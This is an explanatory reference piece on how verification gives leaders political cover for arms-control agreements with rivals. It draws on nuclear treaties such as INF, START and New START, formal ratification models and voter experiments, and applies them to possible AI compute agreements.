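# Verification as political cover for AI agreements with a rival

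## What verification does, technically and politically

Arms control means agreeing with a rival to limit weapons or other technology with military uses. The United States made a series of these agreements on nuclear weapons, first with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. More recently, researchers have begun to work out what similar agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would require, with the United States and China as the obvious parties.

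A leader who signs an AI agreement with a rival takes a political risk at home. Even if the leader is convinced that a limit kept by both sides would make the country safer, critics can say that the rival will cheat and that only someone naive would sign. Doves, leaders known for favouring compromise, are the most vulnerable to this charge. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes a "credibility gap" that dovish presidents face when they argue for arms reductions. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reviewing twenty-five years of negotiations, concluded that domestic politics had held back arms control as much as any other factor.

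Verification means judging whether the other side is keeping an agreement, so that nobody has to take its word. It is the usual reply to critics of an agreement with a rival. Ronald Reagan summed up the idea as "trust but verify" when he argued for a missile treaty with Moscow to Americans in 1987.

### Monitoring and judgment

*Witness for the Prosecution*, from the Arms Control Association, defines monitoring as collecting the data and verification as deciding, at the political level, whether a party is meeting its obligations. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts. The treaty text defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring systems gather information. Analysts sort it, compare sources and try to clear up ambiguities. Political leaders then decide whether the findings amount to a violation. If there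 is a violation, they choose a response, which can range from a quiet diplomatic question to building new weapons or withdrawing from the treaty.

Woolf calls the evaluation stage "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty language is sometimes vague and the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt, so someone has to decide how much doubt the country can accept.

No treaty is completely verifiable, and governments have differed over time on how much verification is enough. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of spotting a militarily significant violation early enough to offset it. Reagan's officials thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union might get away with small breaches that did no military harm but still embarrassed Washington. They asked for "effective verification", which had to catch those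 breaches too. In practice, Woolf notes, the two standards looked much alike when officials defended a treaty before the Senate. Adequate verification is therefore whatever level of assurance a government decides is enough, so one administration can reject the same satellites and inspectors that another accepted.

### What there is to monitor

National technical means are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as reconnaissance satellites, radar and signals interception. They need no permission, and the United States and Russia would use them with or without a treaty, but they work better when the watched state cooperates. Chayes (2006) recalls in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that during the Cold War each side opened the roofs of its missile silos as the other's satellite passed over, to show that the declared missiles were still in place.

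On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside the places an agreement covers. Under the 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, inspectors could arrive at short notice and check that a deployed missile carried no more warheads than its owner had listed. Satellites can count missiles but cannot see how many warheads are inside each one. Inspection also has a political value that satellites lack, because it requires the host's consent and a leader can therefore present access as a concession by the rival.

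Both methods need something physical to observe. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy, but the hardware used to train it can be observed. A large model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of examples. Each calculation is simple, but there are so many that developers use specialised chips that perform a great number at once, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). The most capable, or "frontier", models need thousands of these chips, which share the work and must constantly pass results to each other. This goes fastest when the chips sit close together with very fast connections between them, which is why developers use large data centres. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the dependence on hardware: "There is no frontier AI without frontier compute."

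Compute means either the operations used to train or run AI systems or the chips that perform them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the standard reasons for controlling AI through compute. Advanced training takes many chips, large numbers of chips are detectable, chips are easy to count, and few companies can make them. An agreement could set a compute threshold above which a training run or a cluster of chips falls under the rules. Proposals for checking compliance range from satellite images of data centres to chip-based verification, which uses features in or attached to the chips to show where they are or what work they have done.

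Distributed training is a weak point in the case for verifying compute. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a frontier-scale data centre uses too much power and land to hide, but newer training methods make it more feasible to spread a large run over scattered hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) counters that these methods change how developers arrange their chips but not how many they need, so the leading developers will still want vast quantities. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that counting chips may be more reliable than looking for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres appear difficult to find.

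### Detecting, deterring, reassuring

Woolf lists three objectives for a verification system. The most obvious is to detect violations early enough to respond.

In principle, verification deters cheating by making it easier to detect. A government that is thinking of cheating has to weigh the gain against the chance of discovery and the consequences. Hiding the activity also costs money, since it may require new or altered facilities, and it can leave the cheater less confident in the military value of the hidden weapons. It is harder to say how much verification deterred cheating during the Cold War. Chayes, who had been Under Secretary of the US Air Force, thought that the weapons themselves supplied far more of the deterrence than the verification process did. She also noted that there were few violations of the US-Soviet agreements. Verification may have deterred cheating, but violations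 would also have been rare if neither side had much wish to cheat.

For a leader facing critics, the most important job of verification is reassurance. A state that complies with an agreement wants to know that others are complying too, and in a democracy, more people need to know this than the officials who read the intelligence. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) noted that the people who design verification systems know their work must withstand scrutiny from Congress and the public.

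These jobs can conflict. Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned that a system designed to catch everything turns up so many ambiguities and suspicions that it erodes confidence. A system designed mainly to inspire confidence breeds complacency and tempts the parties to stretch the limits. Krass offered no formula for the right balance and thought that a change in political conditions could upset any balance the parties found.

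### Real cover and apparent cover

Political cover is a reason a leader can give critics at home to defend an otherwise risky policy. Political scientists also use the phrase outside arms control. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders who expect negotiated concessions to hurt them badly at home are likely to seek an international legal ruling instead. They can then tell critics that a court decided the matter.

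Like a court ruling, verification spares leaders from having to say "I trust them". But unlike a ruling, which is made once, verification keeps producing findings. Inspectors come back every year, and leaders may come to regret this if a report shows that the critics were right.

Verification gives a leader real political cover when the monitoring would probably catch important cheating in time for the country to respond. Without that capability, the cover is only apparent, even if the leader's assurances sound the same. Voters have great trouble telling the difference. Much of the monitoring is secret because it overlaps with military intelligence, and Krass observed in a book for SIPRI that the technology is too complex for most people to assess even if governments published everything.

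Both sides of the argument have exploited this. *Politics of verification*, a Reagan-era article in *World Policy Journal*, describes supporters of arms control who liked to say that American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, and opponents who drew up long lists of violations and frightening scenarios of future ones. The article judges both positions exaggerated. The licence-plate claim is an example of apparent cover because, even if true, it has no bearing on how many warheads are inside a missile.

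The Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows how governments can cite inspections as assurance about limits that the inspections cannot check. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012. The treaty had no verification provisions, and the Bush administration said it needed none because the START inspections would continue. Woolf points out that those inspections could not have established whether either side had complied. The two governments had never agreed on which warheads to count, so each declared a number that the other could not confirm. The administration also argued that neither side had any interest in evading limits it had already planned to meet, which was probably the better argument. But that is a reason to do without verification, and it would be of little use to a leader whose critics think the rival wants to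 cheat.

Good detection can also fail to provide political cover. Woolf records that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties with Moscow no matter how closely the United States could monitor compliance, because they expected Washington to discover violations and then do nothing. Chayes recalls the strategist Fred Iklé's question, "After Detection ... What?" A leader who wants real cover also needs a plan for responding to violations.

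No answer will satisfy some critics. According to a Stimson Center text on the treaty banning chemical weapons, debates over verification usually stand in for larger political issues, and people who disagree about a rival's motives will disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable.

### Reciprocal and conditional promises

The terms of a deal can also provide political cover. In a reciprocal commitment, both sides accept matching or comparable limits and inspections, which answers the complaint that the leader gave something away for nothing. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and gave each the right to inspect the other.

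A conditional commitment binds only while a stated condition holds, usually the rival's own compliance. This addresses the fear of being the only party still keeping the rules. For example, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, but only if the United States did the same, according to a Russian state media report (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*).

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The United States did not take up Putin's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S.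 to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement laid out no steps toward limits. China has less reason to accept limits because it has far fewer warheads, with more than 600 against more than 5,000 for each of the other two, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

### Whom an American president has to persuade

How much cover a president needs depends partly on the legal form of the deal. Under American law, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present and voting, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted against it.

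The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes other ways the Senate can shape or stop a treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act, and the treaty may then stay there from one Congress to the next. Senators can also, by a simple majority, add reservations and other conditions to the resolution of ratification, the text on which they finally vote. Such conditions can affect verification. Before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Chayes writes, Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions, including a right to refuse certain inspections on national security grounds.

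Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of the United States' international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). The rest are executive agreements, which a president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Most of these are congressional-executive agreements, which rest on ordinary legislation passed by both houses. Others draw their authority from an earlier treaty or, in the case of sole executive agreements, from the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents also make political commitments, which are not legally binding.

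Arms control is a partial exception to this freedom. The U.S. Code, in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars the government from using existing legislation to take on an obligation that would limit American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it does so by treaty or Congress passes a further law authorising it. The Justice Department advised the White House in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) that Congress could authorise an executive agreement changing even an existing arms control treaty, without separate Senate consent.

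An AI agreement would fit these rules awkwardly. A ceiling on the training of commercial models is not clearly a limit on "armaments", so a president could argue that it needed neither a treaty nor a new law. Opponents could argue that anything so important to military power needed one or the other. Congress can also require a review whatever form the agreement takes, as it did with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required the president to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, binding or not.

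## Why a leader's word is not enough, and how verification can replace trust

Presidents usually know far more about a rival than the people who must approve a deal with it, because they read classified intelligence and can consult specialists in missiles or computer chips. When a president says an agreement is safe, senators and voters have to work out whether the president has seen good evidence or just wants an agreement. Much of the research on this problem concerns the leader's reputation, because the same assurance is more convincing from some leaders than from others.

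### The Nixon-to-China argument

In February 1972 Richard Nixon went to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong, whose government the United States did not recognise. Nixon had built his career on anti-communism and first become famous for pursuing Alger Hiss, an alleged Soviet spy in the State Department. Two months before the trip, the Democratic senator Mike Mansfield said that "only a Republican, perhaps only a Nixon" could have made the opening to China and survived politically. The remark became a proverb, "only Nixon could go to China", which people now apply to hawks who make peace.

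*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) sets out the usual explanation. Doves like cooperation for its own sake, so when a dove proposes a deal, voters learn little about whether conditions are right for one. Hawks prefer confrontation and would propose a deal only if the case for it were strong, so voters can learn something from a hawk's proposal even though they cannot see the intelligence behind it. A car dealer's advice not to buy a car is worth listening to for the same reason. The argument works only if the audience knows less than the leader, which is one reason Goldfien expects hawks to lose their advantage in autocracies.

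The proverb that only Nixon could go to China fits his own case less well than its fame suggests. The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* points out that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, invited Senator Mansfield before he invited Nixon, and that Nixon then had Mansfield's trip postponed until after his own. Mansfield had called for ending China's isolation as early as 1968, and he won re-election in 1970 with more than 60 percent of the vote. Nixon's record did not silence the right either. The conservative writer William F. Buckley, who travelled to Beijing with the press, said afterwards that America had lost "any remaining sense of moral mission in the world".

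So a Democrat could probably have gone to China too, because opinion had already shifted, but might still have met more resistance than Nixon did. Winning one Senate race is much easier than defending the policy as president. The opening to China happened only once, under Nixon, so we cannot separate the effect of his reputation from that of the public mood.

### How voters treat hawks and doves

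An experiment can separate the effect of the leader from that of the policy by describing the same policy to everyone and changing only the leader. Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of such experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and concluded that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran one of them in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens. Everyone read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, a time of great tension with China, particularly in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether Richards was described as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half of the respondents then read that he had removed troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, while the other half read that he had left things as they were. All of them said whether they approved of how he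 was doing his job.

Compared with leaving things alone, the conciliatory policy raised disapproval by 35 percentage points when a dove pursued it and by 12 when a hawk did, a 23-point advantage for the hawk.

The researchers next told respondents how China had reacted, and asked again. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost approval, but the dove lost significantly more. If China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval compared with a hawk who had done nothing, but the dove still lost approval.

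That last result matters for political cover because a verification report that finds the rival in compliance is also good news about how a policy turned out, and in this experiment good news did not remove the dove's disadvantage. Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Verification could plausibly help with confidence, since it gives people a reason to believe in a policy whoever proposed it. It is harder to see how verification could make a dove look more moderate, except perhaps by showing that the dove had bargained hard over inspections.

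The experiment compared hawks with doves, not agreements with and without inspections, so it did not test either possibility. Richards also made his concession before he knew what China would do, which left him very exposed. The 23-point gap might have been smaller if China had accepted matching limits and let inspectors in.

Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, used a model to reach a more qualified conclusion about hawks. Two states deal with each other twice, and neither knows at first whether the other is willing to cooperate. One state has a more hawkish party and a more dovish party, and its voters choose between them after seeing the first round. When trust is low but continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to begin cooperating is a moderate hawk, someone from the more hawkish party with middling views. Doves are better at getting the other side to cooperate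 in the short run, but mutual cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. One plausible reason is that a dovish successor has little wish to undo a hawk's agreement, while a hawkish successor may be glad to undo a dove's.

Later work supports the idea that doves have an advantage abroad. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) argues that a hawk's gesture can look insincere to the country that receives it, and that this could offset the hawk's advantage at home. A dove may therefore find it easier to reach an agreement but harder to get it approved. Like the earlier experiment, this research is about leaders' reputations, and it leaves open whether good monitoring could help a dove win approval at home the way a hawk's reputation does.

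### A model of the vote

Kreps and colleagues accept that doves have a credibility problem but doubt that it stops them from making agreements. They ask what a dove has to give up to make one. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

Their model has three domestic players. The president negotiates an arms treaty. The pivotal legislator casts the deciding vote on it, which in a full US Senate is the 67th vote in favour. The endorser is a legislator who specialises in foreign affairs and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Most legislators lack this expertise. During the 1979 debate on the SALT II missile treaty, Senator Lawton Chiles said the subject "hurts your head" and that most senators looked for a colleague they could trust.

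The world is in either a good state, where the rival will keep the treaty, or a bad state, where it will not and cuts are unsafe. The president and the endorser know which state they are in, but the pivotal legislator knows only that the good state has probability q.

Each player at home wants two things that compete for money: consumption at home and influence abroad. The model gives a player's payoff as

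(1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and m_F is the rival's share. The first part, 1 − m_D, is what remains for consumption. The fraction m_D / (m_D + m_F) is the country's portion of what the two states are competing over, such as territory or influence, and it grows when the country spends more relative to its rival. The weight g, which is high for hawks and low for doves, measures how much the player cares about that contest compared with consumption.

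Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the United States devotes 0.30 of its resources to the military and its rival 0.20, and a treaty would have each of them cut by 0.05. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.20 while the United States goes down to 0.25. For a dove with g = 1 and a hawk with g = 1.5, the formula gives these payoffs:

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
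|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 1) | 1.300 | 1.375 | 1.306 |
| Hawk (g = 1.5) | 1.600 | 1.688 | 1.583 |

Both presidents do best if the rival complies. If the rival breaks the treaty, the United States still saves 0.05 in resources by cutting, but its share of the contest falls from 0.600 to 0.556, a loss of about 0.044. The dove is therefore slightly better off with a broken treaty than with no treaty. The hawk weighs the loss 1.5 times as heavily, so the hawk would be better off with no treaty.

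The dove in this example knows the rival will cheat, but signs because they already wanted to cut spending and the treaty gives them an excuse. Kreps and colleagues note that arms control provides "cover" for such cuts. Critics may therefore be wrong to call a dove gullible. A more awkward criticism is that the dove would sign whether or not the rival planned to cheat, so observers can learn nothing about the rival from the signature.

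The president first proposes a level of cuts, and the rival accepts if the cuts are deep enough. The endorser then decides whether to back the treaty before the pivotal legislator votes. If the treaty fails, the president suffers a political loss, c.

For most presidents, the signature is informative enough that the legislator does not need the endorser. An extreme hawk will not make even the smallest cuts that the rival would accept, so there is no treaty to vote on. Presidents in the middle, including moderate doves, would not want the proposed cuts if the rival were going to cheat, so the legislator can infer from the proposal that the rival will comply. The legislator cannot make that inference when the president is so dovish that, even if the rival were going to cheat, the deepest cuts the legislator would approve would look attractive.

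### Why good deals sometimes fail

Suppose such a president brings home a safe treaty, but the endorser thinks the cuts go too far and will not back it. The legislator would gladly approve the treaty if they knew it was safe. But if they always approved such treaties, the president would bring home the same treaty even when it was unsafe. The only way to discourage this is to reject some of them, so that a president with an unsafe treaty runs a real risk of humiliation, but this means that some safe treaties are rejected too.

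In the appendix to their article, Kreps and colleagues work out how often the legislator has to approve. Write b for what the president would gain, compared with no treaty, from a treaty that the rival breaks. The probability of approval is then

c / (c + b)

If a president would lose as much from a failed vote as he would gain from an unsafe treaty, the legislator approves half the time. If he would gain three times as much as he would lose, approval falls to a quarter. For any given loss from a failed vote, a more dovish president has a worse chance of approval because he gains more from an unsafe treaty. The probability is better read as the risk a president faces when nobody can be sure how the last few senators will vote, since real senators do not vote at random.

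The president can instead ask for smaller cuts that the endorser will back without payment, and those are certain to pass. The model does not determine which course a president will choose. In the riskier case, the legislator sometimes rejects safe treaties and sometimes approves unsafe ones.

### Why a bought endorsement still counts

The president can also win the endorser's support with a concession, usually more defence spending on something the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this the ratification premium. A concession on an unrelated matter would look unseemly and undermine the endorser's claim that the whole package is good for national security.

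The model shows why an endorsement can be informative even when the president has bought it. The endorser is a hawk who knows whether the rival will comply, and who suffers more from cuts if it will not. The endorser therefore demands more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. To use invented figures, a senator might want $5 billion of new submarines to accept a treaty that the rival will keep, and $20 billion to accept one that it will break. Colleagues can then conclude that the treaty is safe if the senator settles for $6 billion, and should vote against it if the president has to offer $20 billion.

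The endorser's hawkishness is what makes this work. A dove who knew the same secrets might have supported the unsafe treaty for nothing.

The inference depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. Other legislators have to see the payment, which the model assumes. They must also have a fair idea of what the endorser would have demanded in each case, and a shrewd senator has good reason to keep that vague. The formal solution also assumes that the pivotal legislator gets nothing from the payment. If the submarines would also be built in the pivotal legislator's state, the president might be able to win that legislator's vote even for an unsafe treaty.

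Party politics increases the concessions a president must make to win Senate approval. In the model, opposition legislators can gain something just from denying the president a victory, which makes them behave as if they were more hawkish. From outside, it is hard to tell a senator who fears the rival from one who dislikes the president. Kreps and colleagues conclude that polarisation makes more presidents count as doves and increases the concessions they must make, particularly if they are Democrats. Polarisation also gives presidents a reason to bypass the Senate by using executive agreements.

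The model does not include voters. Kreps and colleagues justify this with a Pew Research Center survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START. A majority supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. When the public knows so little about a treaty, a president needs political cover mainly with senators. An AI agreement might attract much more public attention, in which case the results of Mattes and Weeks would matter more.

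### Where verification fits in the model

The model has no separate symbol for verification. Kreps and colleagues treat the effectiveness of monitoring as one of the things that determine whether the world is in the good state, along with the rival's preferences and general trustworthiness. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the model cannot show how much the ratification premium would fall with better inspections. It also does not distinguish a rival that complies because it has no wish to cheat from one that complies because it expects to be caught.

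The model does suggest two ways in which verification could help a dove, although the paper does not develop them. If everyone can see that the monitoring is good, the pivotal legislator has grounds for a higher q. If only people with access to secrets can judge the monitoring, the legislator's q hardly changes, and the president still needs an endorser to vouch for the monitoring.

The other way is through the president's own incentives. In the model, a dove who gets an unsafe treaty approved suffers no political penalty when the rival breaks it. If inspectors would probably expose the cheating while the president was still in office, and the political penalty from the scandal would exceed b, the dove would no longer want to sign an unsafe treaty. Their signature would then be as informative as a more hawkish president's. In the example above, b is only 0.006, so a fairly small penalty would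 be enough. The dove could then make the unusual but good argument that inspectors will embarrass them if they are wrong about the treaty. This works only if the findings become public soon enough to hurt the president politically.

### How much trust a deal needs

Another small calculation can separate trust in the rival from confidence in the monitoring. It is this reference's illustration, not part of the model by Kreps and colleagues.

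Suppose a legislator believes that the rival will comply with probability q. If it does, the country gains B. If it cheats, the country loses L. The legislator should approve the deal if

q · B > (1 − q) · L

This is the same as requiring q to be greater than L / (B + L). If B is 10 and L is 20, the legislator needs to be more than about 67 percent sure that the rival will comply, which is a lot of confidence to have in a rival they distrust.

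Suppose monitoring catches cheating in time to respond in 90 percent of cases. A caught violation still does some harm, say 2, because the country has lost time and must rebuild what it gave up. The expected loss if the rival cheats is then 0.9 × 2 plus 0.1 × 20, or 3.8. The trust needed falls to 3.8 / 13.8, or about 28 percent. The legislator can now vote for the deal even if they think the rival will probably cheat.

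The result depends heavily on how good the legislator believes the monitoring to be:

| Believed chance of catching cheating in time | Expected loss if the rival cheats | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 67% |
| 50% | 11 | 52% |
| 90% | 3.8 | 28% |
| 100% | 2 | 17% |

Verification replaces much of the trust that a deal requires, but not all of it, because even with perfect detection, a violation does some damage before anyone can respond.

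The word "believed" in the table matters because legislators vote according to how likely they think detection is. Suppose a legislator's trust in the rival is 40 percent and monitoring actually catches 90 percent of cheating. The deal's expected value is then 0.4 × 10 minus 0.6 × 3.8, a gain of about 1.7. But if the legislator believes the chance of detection is only 50 percent, the same calculation gives a loss of 2.6. The legislator votes no, and the president has no political cover for a deal that would have been safe for the country.

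Overestimating how much cheating the monitors will catch is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the monitoring catches only half of all cheating but the legislator believes it catches 90 percent, the deal passes even though the true detection rate makes it too risky. The president has political cover for now, because cover depends on what the audience believes about the monitoring, but the country is not safe, because the monitors miss too much. A government that wants both cover and safety has to build good monitoring and convince sceptics that it is good.

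The trust needed also depends on how much harm a caught violation does, which depends on how the government responds. Suppose detection stays at 90 percent but the government hesitates, so that the harm from a caught violation is 15 instead of 2. The expected loss rises to 15.5 and the trust needed to 61 percent, nearly as much as with no monitoring. This is the reasoning behind the old complaint that Washington would discover Soviet violations and do nothing about them.

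The calculation leaves out two opposing effects of monitoring. Good monitoring may deter a rival from cheating, so it would raise q as well as lower the threshold. But monitoring can also produce false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

It also takes the legislator's belief about detection as given, and a dove will find it hard to change that belief. Someone who wants an agreement badly enough to sign an unsafe one has the same motive to exaggerate how well it can be monitored. If the satellite pictures are secret, a dove's assurance that satellites will detect cheating is not much better than an assurance that the rival will comply, because legislators have to take the dove's word for both. A dove is better off with evidence that sceptics can examine for themselves, such as inspection rights written into a treaty. Where the evidence has to stay secret, the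 dove needs a hawk who has seen it and will vouch for it.

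## How Reagan used "trust but verify" to sell the 1987 missile treaty

Ronald Reagan had spent decades earning credibility as a hawk, but he still made verification central to his case for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed in Washington on December 8, 1987. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. It shows how a leader can use verification as political cover, though it is hard to tell how much of Reagan's cover came from the inspections and how much from his own credibility.

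### A Russian proverb

Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, taught Reagan the phrase. The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014) dates their first meeting to January 1984, after he had read one of her books. They met more than 20 times during his presidency, according to Meduza's *Suzanne Massie, former Reagan advisor known as the woman who ended the* (2025), and she gave him Russian jokes and sayings. One of the sayings was *doveryai, no proveryai*, "trust, but verify", which rhymes in Russian. He used it with Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, according to New Kontinent's *Suzanne Massie, ‘Reagan’s Window on the Soviet Union,’ Dies at 94*.

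At the signing ceremony, Reagan called "trust but verify" an old Russian maxim and warned that his own pronunciation might give Gorbachev difficulty (Reagan, 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting," the audience laughed, and Reagan said, "I like it."

The maxim may not have been very old. In February 1938 *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, ran an article about how the party should supervise its own members, headlined "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify". Reagan's secretary of state, Shultz, in *Remembering Reagan*, thought the president was really repeating a favourite American joke. Mr Dooley, a fictional Chicago barman, had advised people to trust everybody but cut the cards. Cutting the cards is a helpful comparison because it is routine and no player takes it as an accusation.

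When Reagan said "trust but verify", he conceded that the Soviets might cheat, so critics who called them untrustworthy were not contradicting him. This shifted the argument from the Soviets' character, on which he had long agreed with his conservative critics, to whether the inspections would catch a violation. The phrase also let him be friendly and suspicious at the same time. Time magazine described an August 1987 speech in which he welcomed progress towards the treaty but also accused Moscow of massacring civilians in Afghanistan. The saying was Russian, so Gorbachev could hardly take offence at it.

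Taken literally, "trust but verify" is a little odd, since people who trust someone have less reason to check. It also leaves open how much checking is enough and what to do if the checks find a violation. Both supporters and opponents of a nuclear deal with Iran quoted it in 2015. To persuade senators, Reagan needed inspections whose details they could examine.

### What the inspectors could do

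The United States had been proposing on-site inspections to Moscow for more than 30 years, with little success. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history of the American inspection agency, describes one of the few precedents. The Stockholm Document of 1986 let 35 countries send small teams to watch each other's large military exercises, and they carried out five such inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty entitled the United States and the Soviet Union to more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

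The inspections depended on an exchange of data, because an inspector who counts the missiles at a base learns little without a declared number to compare against. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and sites as of November 1, 1987, and attached photographs and site diagrams. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), each also had to notify the other whenever it moved a missile or launcher.

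The treaty then provided for several kinds of visit:

| Inspection | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First months, from July 1988 | Check the declared numbers at each site |
| Elimination | Until mid-1991 | Watch the other side destroy its missiles |
| Close-out | When a site stopped missile work | Confirm that the work had ended |
| Short-notice | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five | Look for banned missiles at current and former sites |
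| Portal monitoring | Continuous, for up to 13 years | Watch what left one factory in each country |

Harahan records that American teams of ten had 60 days to carry out baseline inspections at 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams had 31 sites to inspect in the United States and five allied countries in Western Europe. The short-notice quotas listed by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation add up to 185 visits for each side over 13 years.

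The most unusual arrangement was at Votkinsk, a town near the Urals, where up to 30 Americans could live beside a missile factory and watch its gates day and night. The factory had assembled the SS-20, the three-warhead missile that had alarmed Western Europe. It also assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike from outside, and missiles left the factory inside canisters.

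Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, explains the solution in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history. Inspectors could open a canister a few times a year, often enough for the statisticians to be fairly confident of catching an SS-20. Glitman half seriously suggested an X-ray machine for the rest. A scientist told him that anything powerful enough would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators wrote a scanning machine into the treaty anyway, and engineers later built one. The Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages up to six times a year so American satellites could check for SS-20s inside.

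A Soviet team of the same size could live at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The team had less to look for than the Americans at Votkinsk, but its presence made the arrangement reciprocal.

By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). At Marshall, Texas, Glitman watched workers destroy the last Pershing by running its engine until the fuel was gone and then crushing the frame.

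### Why a total ban was easier to check

At Reykjavik the two leaders had agreed on a different arrangement, under which each side would keep 100 warheads on missiles outside Europe. For the Soviet Union that would have meant about 33 SS-20s in Asia, along with the bases and crews to operate them. An American who spotted an SS-20 would have found it hard to tell whether it was one of the 33 or an extra one, because the missiles travelled on large vehicles. Moscow could also have moved them west in a crisis, which is why Washington wanted worldwide limits.

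In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up all Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the shorter-range ones too. Inspectors would not have to count missiles after the deadline for destroying them, because a single SS-20 anywhere would be a violation. The treaty also banned production and flight tests, so neither side could pass off illegal work as part of a permitted programme.

Verification was also a reason to broaden the ban. The United States had wanted to keep ground-launched cruise missiles with conventional warheads, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether a cruise missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* reports that Washington accepted a ban on both kinds because of verification problems and Soviet objections.

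A total ban does not make everything easy to check. The SS-25 still caused trouble because it was a legal missile that resembled a banned one. A ban also doesn't help inspectors find missiles at a secret site if they may visit only listed sites. The Americans had originally asked for the right to visit sites that weren't listed.

### The retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Time magazine described "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites on 24 hours' notice, and reported that some hard-liners hoped the plan would make Moscow reject the whole agreement.

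Moscow accepted it instead. In April, Gorbachev offered Shultz more thorough verification than the Americans were ready for, according to the National Security Archive. Washington now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected, and a Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

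Glitman remembered months of what he called "nightmare, dream" syndrome. His team would have a nightmare about a way the Soviets could cheat, dream up a rule to prevent it, and find another loophole the next day. Every new rule also gave the Soviets the same access to American sites. Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council named this the "Fruit Loops problem", because under the American proposal the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory.

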